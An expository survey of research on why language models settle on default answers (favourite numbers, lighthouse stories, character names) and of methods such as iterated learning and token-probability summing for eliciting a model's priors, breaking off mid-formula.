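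The finished models did share some broader habits. When choosing a number from 1 to 30, base models gave 10 and 20 slightly more than an even share of probability, while finished models typically gave them 6% of that share. Base models chose 1 about a third as often as a typical number between the endpoints, and finished models almost never chose it. Kubovy and Psotka conjectured that people choose 7 because it looks spontaneous, as it is not an endpoint, an even number or a multiple of 3. Their explanation fits the avoidance of endpoints but doesn't cover round numbers. Ansari suggests that post-training data may carry human habits of choosing numbers, but did not test this.

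The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the base and finished models saw different prompt formats, which could explain some of the changes between them. Format alone can change a favourite, as it did when Qwen3-1.7B switched from 12 to 15. Second, a finished model has usually gone through several kinds of post-training, and comparing the first and last versions cannot show which kinds mattered. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) makes this criticism of most research on how post-training affects creative writing. According to work that Skobelev and colleagues cite, some model lines lose most of their variety while learning from example replies, and others lose it later, while learning from people's preferences between replies.

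### Raters who prefer familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation for why learning from preferences makes a model's replies less varied. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If the people who rate a model's replies share this tendency, they will rate more typical replies slightly higher, even when the alternatives are just as good. Zhang and colleagues call this *typicality bias*.

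Researchers looked for a preference for typical text in HelpSteer, a public collection of replies that people rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and used two large base models to measure how probable each reply was. Raters tended to find the more probable reply more helpful. This is good evidence that raters prefer typical text, but equally correct replies may still differ in quality. The more probable reply may also be clearer, which would be a good reason to prefer it.

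To see what such a preference does in training, write the reward for a reply *y* as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y),$$

leaving out random noise. Here π_base(*y*) is the base model's probability for the reply, and α is the strength of the typicality bias. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, and a number β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible solution to this problem has a known form:

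$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Substituting the reward into this formula turns the typicality term into a second power of the base probability, π_base(*y*)^(α/β), which multiplies the one already there. Therefore

$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

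Equally good answers have the same last factor, so it cancels out when they are compared. Among these answers, the tuned probability of each is its base probability raised to a power above 1, rescaled so that their probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a base model gives three equally good answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that γ is 3. Raising each probability to the power γ gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each of these by their sum, 0.160, gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. This has the same effect on the three answers as lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to one third. With γ at 10, the first answer would get more than 0.99. A model can therefore acquire a strong default even though no rater thought the favoured answer much better than the others.

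Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. These figures show the direction of the bias but don't give a value for γ in any real system, because they come from a reply's probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply, and because γ also depends on β.

In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a model asked to name a US state kept returning the same few, such as California and Texas. They then asked Claude 4 Sonnet to list states with a probability for each. Averaged over ten trials, these probabilities closely matched how often the states appear in a large public collection of pretraining text. If that collection resembles Claude's training text, the model had kept much of what it learned about how often each state appears, although requests for a single state showed little of it.

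### Where sharpening fits the number study

If tuning raised a base model's probabilities to a power (*sharpening*), the tuned model would spread its answers less evenly than the base model, which is what Ansari found in every pair. Sharpening also fits Qwen3-8B, where 17 was already the favourite and its probability rose from 0.20 to 0.96. But sharpening alone cannot change which answer is the favourite, and 12 of the 15 favourites changed.

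In Gemma-3-4b, for example, the base version gave 5 a probability of 0.060 and 17 a probability of 0.031. Raising these probabilities to the power of 3 would make 5 about seven and a half times as probable as 17, but the finished model gave 17 almost all of the probability. In Qwen3-4B, by contrast, the base version gave 15 and 17 the same probability to three decimal places. Sharpening magnifies small differences, so almost any slight influence in favour of 17 could have decided the result.

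That influence might come from the other factor in the formula. All thirty numbers are correct answers, but raters and the people who write example replies may still think that 17 looks more random than 5 or 20. The formula magnifies this preference too. If β is 0.1, an advantage of 0.3 in true reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 20, enough to overturn the lead of 5 in the example above. This would also explain why finished models avoid round numbers when base models do not, but it is only a possibility because nobody has examined how raters responded to such replies.

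Preference training often begins from a model already trained on example replies, so sharpening would preserve that model's most common number rather than the base model's. A small set of examples might make 17 the most common choice, and preference training might then make it dominant. Testing this would require measuring which numbers the model chooses after each stage of training.

A flaw in the training method can also make a model more likely to give an answer that was neither familiar nor good. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that train a model directly on rankings of better and worse replies. These methods score only the difference between the replies. If training changes the model's internal state in a way that affects good and bad replies almost equally, the score barely changes, so little stops the change from growing. In the paper's experiments, it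 grew until it made a single token, such as "textt" for Llama-2-7B, so probable that the model repeated it endlessly.

This happened in 14 of the 17 base models that Li and colleagues trained with one such method. The base models had typically assigned these tokens probabilities at least 24 million times lower than that of their first choice, so the training could not have sharpened an existing preference. Adding the learned change to an untouched base model reproduced the failure, while random changes of the same size did not. Direct preference optimisation, a widely used method, produced a similar internal change but no collapse. The experiments did not cover number choice, and a model that answers 17 is working normally. But they rule out the general claim that preference training can only strengthen what a base model already favoured.

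### Elias and the lighthouse

Stories are a harder test than numbers, because a model could write almost anything. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four models from different developers five versions of the request "Write a story" and collected 20,000 stories. Of these, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51%, "keeper" in 48% and the name "Elias" in 26%. Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

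These words are rare in human fiction and in the data used to train OLMo 3, one of the four models. The table gives their frequency per million words.

| Word | Stories by the four models | Published novels | Fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data | Fiction in its post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

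The names are much more common in post-training fiction than in novels, which suggests that the pattern began in post-training. Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data, of which 3,053, just under 4%, contained at least one of the 11 words. The proportion was 3.0% among the example replies, 8.0% among the preferred replies in the preference data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning.

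Later papers describe this result more strongly than the evidence allows. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) calls it an end-to-end attribution to source documents, and *Narrative Flattening* credits Hamilton and Mimno with tracing the pattern to preference data. Hamilton and Mimno found the documents from which OLMo 3 could have learned the pattern, but they did not train a model without those documents to see whether the lighthouses disappeared. They also state that frequency alone cannot explain why so few stories have so much influence. For the other three models, they could only infer that similar preference data played a part.

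Sharpening could in principle make a rare kind of story dominant if every other kind were even rarer. Suppose one kind makes up 4% of a model's stories and 96 other kinds make up 1% each. Sharpening with a power of 3 would raise the first kind to 40%, and a power of 4 would raise it to 73%. The training data probably didn't look like this. The 4% in OLMo 3's data includes any story with a word such as "mayor" or "baker", and Hamilton and Mimno found these stories scattered across many topics without dominating any of them. Word counts in training data also don't show how likely the base model was to write a lighthouse story in response to this particular request.

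Hamilton and Mimno suggest that post-training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both of which were common in the stories they examined. A quiet tale about a lighthouse keeper would then be one of the safer choices left. They leave this for future work. If they are right, a default can come from what training discourages as well as from what it rewards, and counting the examples that resemble the default would miss this.

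Mozo Quesada and colleagues found further signs that the particular names a model favours matter less than its tendency to concentrate on a few. They collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models. With ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from one model's stories had the same name about 7% of the time on average. When the prompt banned the usual names, the models concentrated on other names instead, and the share of names found in civil registries fell by more than half. This resembles Ansari's conclusion about numbers, but banning names in a prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't show what training without those names would do.

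An experimenter can show that a particular set of documents causes a default by writing the documents and training a model on them. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports training GPT-4.1 on 7,216 stories about people seeking help. In half of the stories, the person said they were confused, and the helper then mentioned an animal. Helpers from elite universities mentioned one animal, such as otters, and helpers from other universities mentioned another, such as octopuses. The experimenters also swapped the animals between the two groups, so that any difference would come from the characters.

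After training on the stories, when a user expressed confusion in an ordinary conversation, the model mentioned the elite helpers' animal in 49.6% of cases and the other helpers' animal in 21.7%. A user's confusion is no reason to mention either animal, so this default has a known cause but no justification. How strongly the model picked up a habit also depended on which characters showed it. If the same holds for ordinary training data, the number of times a habit appears will not be enough to predict whether a model adopts it.

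### Changing a preference inside the model

Researchers can also investigate a default by changing a trained model's internal values while it is choosing. Huang and Liu did this with Qwen3-8B and the two versions of Qwen3-4B that favoured 17 when choosing a number between 1 and 30. In each model, they looked for a single influential *neuron*. A neuron is a value that the model computes at every token, and it adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that value, to the model's internal state. Setting the neuron to zero removes that pattern without changing the model's weights.

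When the range was 1 to 40, setting one neuron to zero in Qwen3-4B raised the share of answers that were 17 from 0.02 to 0.77. In the other version of Qwen3-4B the share rose from 0.00 to 0.69, and in Qwen3-8B, with a different neuron, from 0.15 to 0.95. Huang and Liu measured these shares on wordings they had not used to find the neurons. As a control, they set 100 random neurons to zero, one at a time, and the probability of 17 never rose by more than 0.003.

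Removing the neuron's contribution made 17 more common, so the neuron does not store a preference for 17. Its normal activity seems to make 17 less common at this range. Huang and Liu selected the neurons partly for their effect at this range, so the size of the effect is not typical of neurons in general. They also searched Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B and found no single neuron that met their criteria.

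The earlier example, in which increasing one activation changed Qwen3-4B's answer from 17 to 15, also depended on the prompt. Huang and Liu chose that prompt because it was the only one of 18 in which changing a neuron had altered the most probable answer. The probabilities of 17 and 15 were already close, at 0.60 and 0.40, and the increase moved them to 0.49 and 0.51. With another wording, where 17 started far ahead of 15, a slightly larger increase narrowed that lead but did not change the answer.

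A neuron that can change an answer may still have little to do with why the model normally gives that answer. Huang and Liu tested this by recording the neuron's value under one instruction and inserting it while the model answered under another. If the neuron carried the instruction's effect, the model's probabilities should have moved toward those it gives under the first instruction. On a scale where 0 means no movement and 1 means a complete match, the three models averaged 0.009, 0.017 and 0.001. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, replacing the whole internal state at the neuron's layer gave 0.42, while replacing only the neuron gave −0.06. Most of what the instruction changed was therefore outside this neuron.

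Huang and Liu leave open where the natural preference for 17 came from and what normally activates the neuron. Ansari's figures for Qwen3-4B narrow the first question a little. In the base model, 15 was just as likely as 17, so most of the concentration on 17 arose after pretraining, unless the difference in prompt format explains it. To find out what favoured 17, researchers would need the post-training data and versions of the model saved between the steps to repeat the training with the suspected examples removed.

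## Recovering a prior by feeding a model's answers back to it

When someone asks a model for a number without giving it evidence, the model's probabilities show its prior directly. Most questions include evidence, so the answer combines the two. For example, if a model predicts the age a 30-year-old man will live to, its answer depends on both what it expects of men's lifespans in general and the fact that this man has reached 30. A single answer doesn't show how much each contributed. *Iterated learning* separates them by using each answer to generate the evidence for the next question. After enough rounds, the starting evidence should no longer affect the answers.

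The idea comes from research on how languages change when each generation learns from the one before. As summarised in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), the theory predicts that a chain of learners gradually loses the original evidence and moves toward the learners' own expectations. Psychologists turned this into a way of measuring people's priors. Zhu and Griffiths adapted it to language models in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024).

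### The procedure

Let *d* stand for some data and *h* for a guess about whatever the data leave unknown. In the lifespan example, *d* is the man's present age and *h* is the age he will reach. The experimenter then repeats three steps:

1. Give the learner the data *d*.
2. Record its guess *h*, which the theory assumes to be a random draw from the posterior, *p*(*h* | *d*) ∝ *p*(*d* | *h*) *p*(*h*).
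3. Generate new data from *p*(*d* | *h*), as if the guess were true. If the model predicted 78, the new age is a random number from 1 to 78.

To see why this recovers the prior, suppose that the guesses in some round already follow the prior *p*(*h*). The new data then follow *p*(*d*), the learner's overall expectation of what data it will see, and the probability that the next guess is *h′* is

$$\sum_{d} p(h' \mid d) \sum_{h} p(d \mid h)\, p(h) = \sum_{d} p(h' \mid d)\, p(d) = p(h').$$

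A round therefore leaves the prior unchanged. If any guess can lead to any other in a single round, the prior is the only distribution that a round leaves unchanged, and the chain approaches it from every starting point. Zhu and Griffiths credit this result to Griffiths and Kalish (2007). The procedure is a *Gibbs sampler*, a standard method that draws several unknown quantities jointly by redrawing one at a time while holding the others fixed. Here the quantities are the guess and the data.

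The proof requires the learner to sample its guesses in proportion to their posterior probabilities, instead of always giving the most probable one. It also requires the experimenter to generate data by the rule that the learner assumes.

### A worked case with two coins

Suppose a learner knows that a coin is either A, which lands heads 80% of the time, or B, which lands heads 20% of the time. The learner's prior for A is 0.7. In each round, the learner sees one flip and guesses which coin produced it. The experimenter then flips the guessed coin for the next round.

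By Bayes' rule, the learner's probability for A is 0.56/0.62 = 0.903 after heads and 0.14/0.38 = 0.368 after tails. If the last guess was A, the next flip is heads with probability 0.8, so the probability that the next guess is also A is

$$0.8 \times 0.903 + 0.2 \times 0.368 = 0.796.$$

If the last guess was B, the same calculation gives 0.2 × 0.903 + 0.8 × 0.368 = 0.475. The long-run share of guesses that are A, *x*, must satisfy *x* = 0.796*x* + 0.475(1 − *x*), so *x* = 0.70, which is the prior. A chain that starts from B approaches this value quickly, with the probability of A reaching 0.48 after one round, 0.63 after two and 0.68 after three.

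Now suppose the learner always names the likelier coin. It says A after heads and B after tails, so A follows A with probability 0.8 and follows B with probability 0.2, and the chain settles at 0.50. It would settle there for any prior between 0.2 and 0.8, and at 1 for any prior above 0.8. An experimenter who took 0.50 for the learner's prior would be wrong and could not tell from the chain's behaviour, because it converges as expected under the theory.

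More evidence per round also slows the chain, because each guess mostly reproduces the one before. With ten flips per round instead of one, a guess of A is followed by another A about 98% of the time. A chain that starts from B would have only a 34% chance of being at A after 12 rounds, still far from 70%.

### What GPT-4's chains settled on

Zhu and Griffiths applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-4, running 100 chains of 12 rounds for each question at temperature 1. The weights stayed fixed, so the model learned only from each prompt. They began with topics that psychologists had already studied in people using the same procedure.

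One experiment tested GPT-4's prior about the strength of causes. GPT-4 read how many of 16 DNA fragments had an active gene when a certain protein was absent, and how many of another 16 did when it was present. It then estimated the corresponding numbers for larger samples. These estimates give the strength of the background causes, *w*₀, and of the protein, *w*₁. If the protein promotes the gene, the gene stays inactive only when both causes fail, so the probability that it is active is 1 − (1 − *w*₀)(1 − *w*₁). If the protein suppresses the gene, that probability is *w*₀(1 − *w*₁). The experimenters used these formulas to generate the counts for the next round. By their statistical test, the chains had settled by round 7 for promoting causes and round 8 for suppressing ones.

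The resulting priors looked much like those of people, but Zhu and Griffiths compared them by eye, because the human results were available only as published figures. They also tested numerically whether the recovered priors could predict new answers. They asked GPT-4 for further causal judgments from samples of 8, 16 and 32 fragments, and compared these judgments with the predictions of three Bayesian models. One model used the elicited prior, one used a uniform prior, and one used a "sparse and strong" prior from psychology, which favours a single strong cause over several weaker ones. In the table, better predictions have a higher correlation and a lower typical error (the root-mean-square deviation).

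| Kind of cause | Measure | Uniform prior | Sparse and strong prior | Elicited prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting | Correlation | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Promoting | Typical error | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Preventive | Correlation | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Preventive | Typical error | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The elicited prior did best on three of the four measures, though most of its margins over the uniform prior were small. On the fourth, the error for preventive causes, the uniform prior did slightly better. The new judgments used the same story about genes and proteins as the chains, so the test provides little evidence about whether the prior would carry over to other topics. GPT-4's priors again resembled people's in four further stories, including one about dogs that wag their tails to music, but this comparison was also made by eye.

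GPT-4 predicted the totals of everyday quantities from partial information, such as a film's final earnings from its earnings so far or a poem's length from the number of a line in it. Its priors peaked at the same values as people's for all six quantities, but the shapes sometimes differed, most of all for the reigns of pharaohs. People overestimate how long pharaohs reigned because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt, and GPT-4's expectations were more accurate.

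The lifespan question shows how the rule for generating data can affect the result. Zhu and Griffiths drew each new age uniformly between zero and the predicted lifespan. A learner who knows this should give long lives less weight, because an age of 30 is half as likely to be drawn from a lifespan of 80 as from one of 40. But the prompt only mentions "a random *T*-year-old man", and a model could reasonably answer from its general expectations about men who reach that age. The chain would then settle on a distribution proportional to *h* × *p*(*h*) instead of the model's prior, *p*(*h*), so a lifespan of 80 would get twice as much weight relative to one of 40 as it has in the prior. This matters less for lifespans, which are mostly of similar length, than for film earnings.

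Zhu and Griffiths then asked GPT-4 to predict future events. It mostly answered direct questions with apologies and broad ranges of dates, so they gave it a year for an earlier milestone and asked when a later one would follow. For example, they asked when AI would surpass humans in every area if it reached human level by a certain year. They then drew a new milestone year uniformly at random between 2024 and the model's answer, and asked again. The median answers were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

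These dates are weaker evidence of a prior than the other results. If GPT-4 added nine years to whatever year it was given, the next milestone would fall on average halfway between 2024 and the last answer, and the answers would settle around an average of 2024 + 2 × 9 = 2042. The chain would converge on a plausible date even if the model had an expectation only about how long superhuman AI would take after human-level AI, and none about when it would arrive. The result would also depend on the choice of 2024 as the earliest year, so researchers could test this explanation by changing that year and checking whether the answers moved with it.

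### False priors from deterministic answers

In one experiment, GPT-4 saw the outcome of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in another hundred. The experimenters then used its prediction as the coin's bias for the next ten flips. The predictions gradually moved to the extremes, consistent with a prior that most coins land almost always heads or almost always tails. Zhu and Griffiths pointed out that people's answers follow a similar pattern when fed back in this way.

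Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, found that a learner with no such expectation would produce the same pattern. Suppose the learner repeats the proportion it has seen, so after 7 heads in 10 flips it predicts 70 in 100. This proportion is the *maximum-likelihood estimate* of the coin's bias, the value that makes the observed flips most probable. The next ten flips come from a coin with a bias of 0.7 and might give 8 heads or 5, and the learner repeats that proportion in turn. Eventually, a round gives ten heads or none. The learner then predicts 100 or 0, and every later round gives the same result. All chains therefore end at all heads or all tails, and the share that end at all heads equals the average proportion of heads at the start.

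This could explain GPT-4's chains. They started from coins with biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so a learner that repeated proportions would end at the two extremes about equally often. Most of the movement toward the extremes would also happen within 12 rounds. If θ is the proportion of heads, θ(1 − θ) is largest for an even split and zero at the extremes. Its average would fall by a tenth in each round, to 28% of its starting value after 12.

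Cui and Yu started chains from every number of heads from 0 to 10 to distinguish a learner that repeats proportions from one that samples from its posterior. A posterior sampler should settle on the same distribution from every start, while the final answers of a learner that repeats proportions depend on where it started. GPT-4o mini behaved almost exactly like the repeating learner, even at temperature 1. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B each converged on its own distribution regardless of the start, and all three distributions gave little weight to coins with extreme biases. The two Claude models' distributions centred on fair coins, while Llama's favoured coins that rarely land heads.

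GPT-4o's chains almost always ended at all heads. The model avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could leave that extreme but not the all-heads one. Cui and Yu regard the avoidance as a real prior and the convergence on all heads as a product of the procedure. They did not test the version of GPT-4 that Zhu and Griffiths had used, so it remains unclear how much of that version's result was an artefact. On lifespans, every model they tested settled on similar answers from different starting points.

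If a chain has run long enough and still depends on its starting point, it is not a working Gibbs sampler. Independence from the starting point is weaker evidence that it is one. Cui and Yu treat agreement between starting points as a sign of sampling, and suggest that a deterministic process that reaches the same result from every start usually has a specific prior behind it. But the learner that always names the likelier of two coins settles at 0.50 from either start, and so does the same kind of learner with a prior of 0.3. The results of the learner that adds nine years to every date also stop depending on where it started. A more direct check would be to give the model the same data many times and see whether its guesses vary as much as its supposed posterior requires.

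### Whether in-context learning is Bayesian

A model may not be sampling from a posterior even if its answers vary. Zhu and Griffiths said their method's key assumption was that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference. Some research supports this assumption. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) trained models on mixtures of tasks in three settings and found that their behaviour matched Bayes-optimal strategies. However, those models learned from purpose-built data rather than the wide range of text that general language models learn from.

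Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested general models against a condition that any Bayesian learner must meet when the order of the data carries no information. Suppose a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and wants a model to predict the rest. Given only those 50 results, the prediction for patient 51 should be the same as the prediction for patient 60:

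$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_1, \ldots, Z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_1, \ldots, Z_n).$$

This is called the *martingale property*. It also means that if the model generates results for patients 51 to 59 and is then given them as input, its prediction for patient 60 may change in any one run but must not change on average. If the prediction does shift on average, the model has in effect updated without evidence, because the generated results contain no new information about the drug.

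Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4. The models read 50 results from a coin-like process and continued the sequence. Most stayed within the range of a reference Bayesian model over the next 25 results, with GPT-4 the main exception, but deviations were more frequent over the next 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diseases. Falck and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis was false.

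They also recognised that long sequences are a harsh test, because a model with a 1% chance of departing from Bayesian behaviour at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. They therefore relied mostly on short sequences and removed outliers before making comparisons. They chose simple, artificial data so that the correct Bayesian answer would be known, but the results therefore don't show how models behave in ordinary use.

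In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that models are not exactly Bayesian but argue that a model can violate the martingale property and still predict almost as well as a Bayesian learner. They measured how much higher the model's average prediction loss was than that of a Bayesian reference, in bits, where predicting a fair coin flip has a loss of 1 bit. After 256 examples of a two-valued sequence, the difference was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter version. Before scoring the models, they mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into the models' probabilities to prevent extreme penalties.

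Comparing a model with a Bayesian learner is more informative after a few examples than after 256, when almost any sensible method gives the same prediction. If the only symbol seen is a 1, a method that predicts from observed frequencies gives every other symbol zero probability, while a Bayesian learner gives them some. With one example and four possible symbols, the two Qwen models were closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the frequency-based one by 3.3 and 3.8 bits. With 256 examples, the difference had almost disappeared. Chlon and colleagues averaged the models' predictions over different orderings of the examples for this comparison, which removes much of the order sensitivity that the dispute is about.

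They traced that sensitivity to *positional encoding*, the information a model receives about each token's position in the text. Small networks they trained without it gave the same prediction for every ordering, while those trained with any of four common kinds did not. Order sensitivity should matter less for iterated learning, because the prompt usually states a total, such as 7 heads in 10 flips, rather than a sequence.

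But a learner that is close to Bayesian on each prediction can still produce a chain that ends far from the prior, because errors accumulate from round to round. In the case with two coins and one flip per round, suppose the learner guesses A one percentage point too often, whatever its last guess was. The chain settles at 0.715 instead of 0.70. With ten flips per round, the same error moves it to about 0.885, because each guess depends much more on the last. A user of the method therefore needs to know how strongly successive guesses depend on each other, as well as how close each guess is to Bayesian.

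The general drift toward a learner's expectations seems to be more robust. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), which studies models trained on the output of earlier models, cites work showing that iterated learning follows similar patterns when the learners are not Bayesian. An experimenter can then learn which answers a model favors, even if their proportions in the chain do not match its prior.

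### Answers that fit no single prior

There may also be no single prior to recover. Suppose a model describes an imaginary cat by its breed, coat, age and hours of sleep. Its probabilities for the coat given the breed, and for the breed given the coat, come from separate prompts, so they need not fit any single joint distribution over cats. In *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) start with a complete description and repeatedly ask the model to redraw one feature given the others, which they list in random order.

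They show that such a chain still settles on a unique long-run distribution, as long as every value always has a nonzero probability. If the model's answers are inconsistent, this distribution is a compromise among them. Redrawing the features in a fixed order may lead to a different compromise from redrawing them in a random order. Convergence therefore doesn't prove that the model had a coherent prior before the experiment.

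The compromise can still be useful. Choi and colleagues had two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 32B, judge 64 claims at a time as true or false and revise each judgment in light of the others. On claimed solutions to school mathematics problems, Llama's accuracy was 89%, compared with 79% when it judged each claim once in random order. On questions about common misconceptions, OLMo's accuracy rose from 71% to 78%. Repeated revision thus drew out knowledge that a single pass had missed, but the gains in accuracy don't show whether the final distribution was what either model "really" expected.

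These chains involve a fixed set of possible values. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when a model repeatedly rewrites whole passages of text, the text can keep changing or fall into a repeating cycle rather than settle.

In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) describe a later method that needs neither chains nor Bayesian models. They give a model many questions that contain no useful evidence, record the probability it assigns to each answer, and find the single distribution that best summarises those probabilities. In one experiment, they asked three small models how far each letter of a coded message had been shifted along the alphabet. The messages were random letters, so all 26 shifts were equally plausible. Gemma 3 4B still concentrated its probability on one small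 shift. Cheng and colleagues think this may reflect the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of 3. Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to larger shifts.

Cheng and colleagues also used questions about social groups where the right answer is that there is not enough information. Gemma 3 4B had similar overall bias scores for disability and religion, but for different reasons. On disability, it gave little probability to "unknown" and divided most of it between the stereotyped answer and the opposite one. On religion, it gave most of its probability to "unknown", and the score came from the small remainder, which leaned toward the stereotype. The method avoids the errors that build up in a chain, but so far they have used it only where the prompt contains no evidence. Their distributions are also averages over many prompts, and individual prompts can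 differ widely even when the average is precise.

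## Reading priors from probabilities, samples and choices

When a prompt contains no evidence, researchers can read a model's expectations without a chain of questions, in four ways.

| Reading | What goes in | What comes out | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | One prompt and a list of possible answers | A probability for each answer | Spelling, the opening words of the reply, replies outside the list |
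| Repeated samples | The same prompt, many times | A count for each answer | Chance and the sampling settings |
| Pairwise choices | Many questions that each offer two options | A place for each option on one scale | The order of the options and the format of the question |
| Written distribution | One prompt that asks for probabilities | The probabilities the model writes down | A possible mismatch with how the model answers |

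### Adding up token probabilities

An answer can take several tokens, and a model can write the same answer in more than one way. Most models, for example, treat "17" with a space before it as different from "17" without one. Ansari therefore adds up the probabilities of both spellings. Let *x* be the prompt and *h* the *prefix*, any text that already begins the reply. The probability that the model's complete answer is *n* is then

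$$P(n) = \sum_{v \in T(n)} \Big[\prod_i P(v_i \mid x, h, v_{<i})\Big] \times P(\text{stop} \mid x, h, v).$$

*T*(*n*) is the set of spellings of *n*, and the product multiplies the probability of each token in a spelling, given the tokens before it. The last factor is the probability that the model stops there. Dividing by the total for all the candidates *C* gives probabilities that sum to 1:

$$q(n) = \frac{P(n)}{\sum_{k \in C} P(k)}.$$

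Suppose a model starts its reply with a 1 with probability 0.9 and with a word such as "Sure" otherwise. After the 1, it writes a 7 with probability 0.8, a 5 with probability 0.15, or stops with probability 0.05. If it always stops after a second digit, *P*(17) is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, *P*(15) is 0.135 and *P*(1) is 0.045. These add up to 0.9, so *q*(17) is 0.72/0.9 = 0.8. Without the probability of stopping, the answer 1 would score 0.9 and appear most likely, because that 0.9 includes the probability of every answer from 10 to 19.

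Small differences in the stopping rule affect what counts as an answer. Huang and Liu accept any character other than a digit as the end of a number, so a reply of "17.5" would count towards 17. Ansari requires the reply, or at least the line, to end after the number. Figures from the two studies are therefore not interchangeable, even for the same model.

Dividing by the candidates' total probability can also hide how rarely the model gives any of them. The base version of Mistral-7B spread its probability over the numbers from 1 to 30 more evenly than any model Ansari kept in the comparison. But only 2.7% of its probability went to complete answers that were just a number, so the even spread described a small and possibly unusual part of its behaviour. Ansari excluded every case where this share was below 10%, including this one.

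To avoid this problem, experimenters often supply a prefix such as "Answer:", after which a number is the natural continuation. But the prefix can itself affect the result, as when it changed Qwen3-1.7B's favourite number. Huang and Liu found that text before the prefix matters too. They asked Qwen3-4B six questions, always with the prefix "The number is", and the average probability of 17 was 0.284 in the ordinary chat format. It rose to 0.854 when they added an empty reasoning block, which gave the model no new grounds for choosing 17. Each figure applies only to the format in which it was measured.

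Models that reason before they answer make this reading harder still. In its default mode, Qwen3-0.6B begins almost every reply by opening a reasoning block, which leaves practically no probability for a number in first place. The probability of the final answer is an average over everything the model might write in that block:

$$P(n \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(n \mid x, r).$$

There are too many possible reasoning texts *r* to list. An experimenter can switch reasoning off, as Ansari did, but this measures a mode that people may seldom use. The alternative is to let the model reason many times and count the answers.

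### Counting repeated samples

Counting replies works with any model that accepts prompts, even if its developer does not reveal token probabilities. Where those probabilities are available, the counts should agree with them. Ansari checked this with 5,000 replies from Qwen3-0.6B. The model's most probable number, 15, appeared in 58.7% of the valid replies, close to the 57.9% calculated from token probabilities.

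With fewer samples, chance makes a model's preferences look stronger than they are. In 100 draws from a fair source of numbers from 1 to 30, some numbers would come up six or seven times and others not at all. The sample's unevenness (its distance from an even split) would average about 0.22. The base version of OLMo-2-7B has a true unevenness of 0.063, so 100 samples would not be enough to distinguish it from a fair source. Earlier studies of number choice typically used about 100 samples.

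Counts also depend on both the model's probabilities and the settings of the program that samples tokens from them. Qwen3-0.6B gave its favourite number a probability of 0.36 at temperature 1 and 0.58 at temperature 0.7. When the program also excluded improbable tokens, the probability rose to 0.80 on one of Ansari's computers and 0.68 on the other. Both computers ran the same model but rounded numbers differently, so different tokens fell below the cutoff. If a model is reported to answer 15 four times out of five, that rate could therefore reflect the settings as much as the model.

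### Fitting a scale to pairwise choices

Some preferences are hard to read from probabilities or counts because the options are long descriptions, such as those of possible states of the world, that a model would never write unprompted. An experimenter can instead show the model two options at a time and ask which it prefers. Mazeika and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) to look for values that had emerged in trained models.

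They fitted a *Thurstonian* model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, to the choices. It assumes that each option *o* has a *utility*, a number that says how strongly the model favours it, and that this number varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve with mean μ(*o*) and standard deviation σ(*o*). The model picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. If the two utilities vary independently, their difference also follows a bell curve, and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

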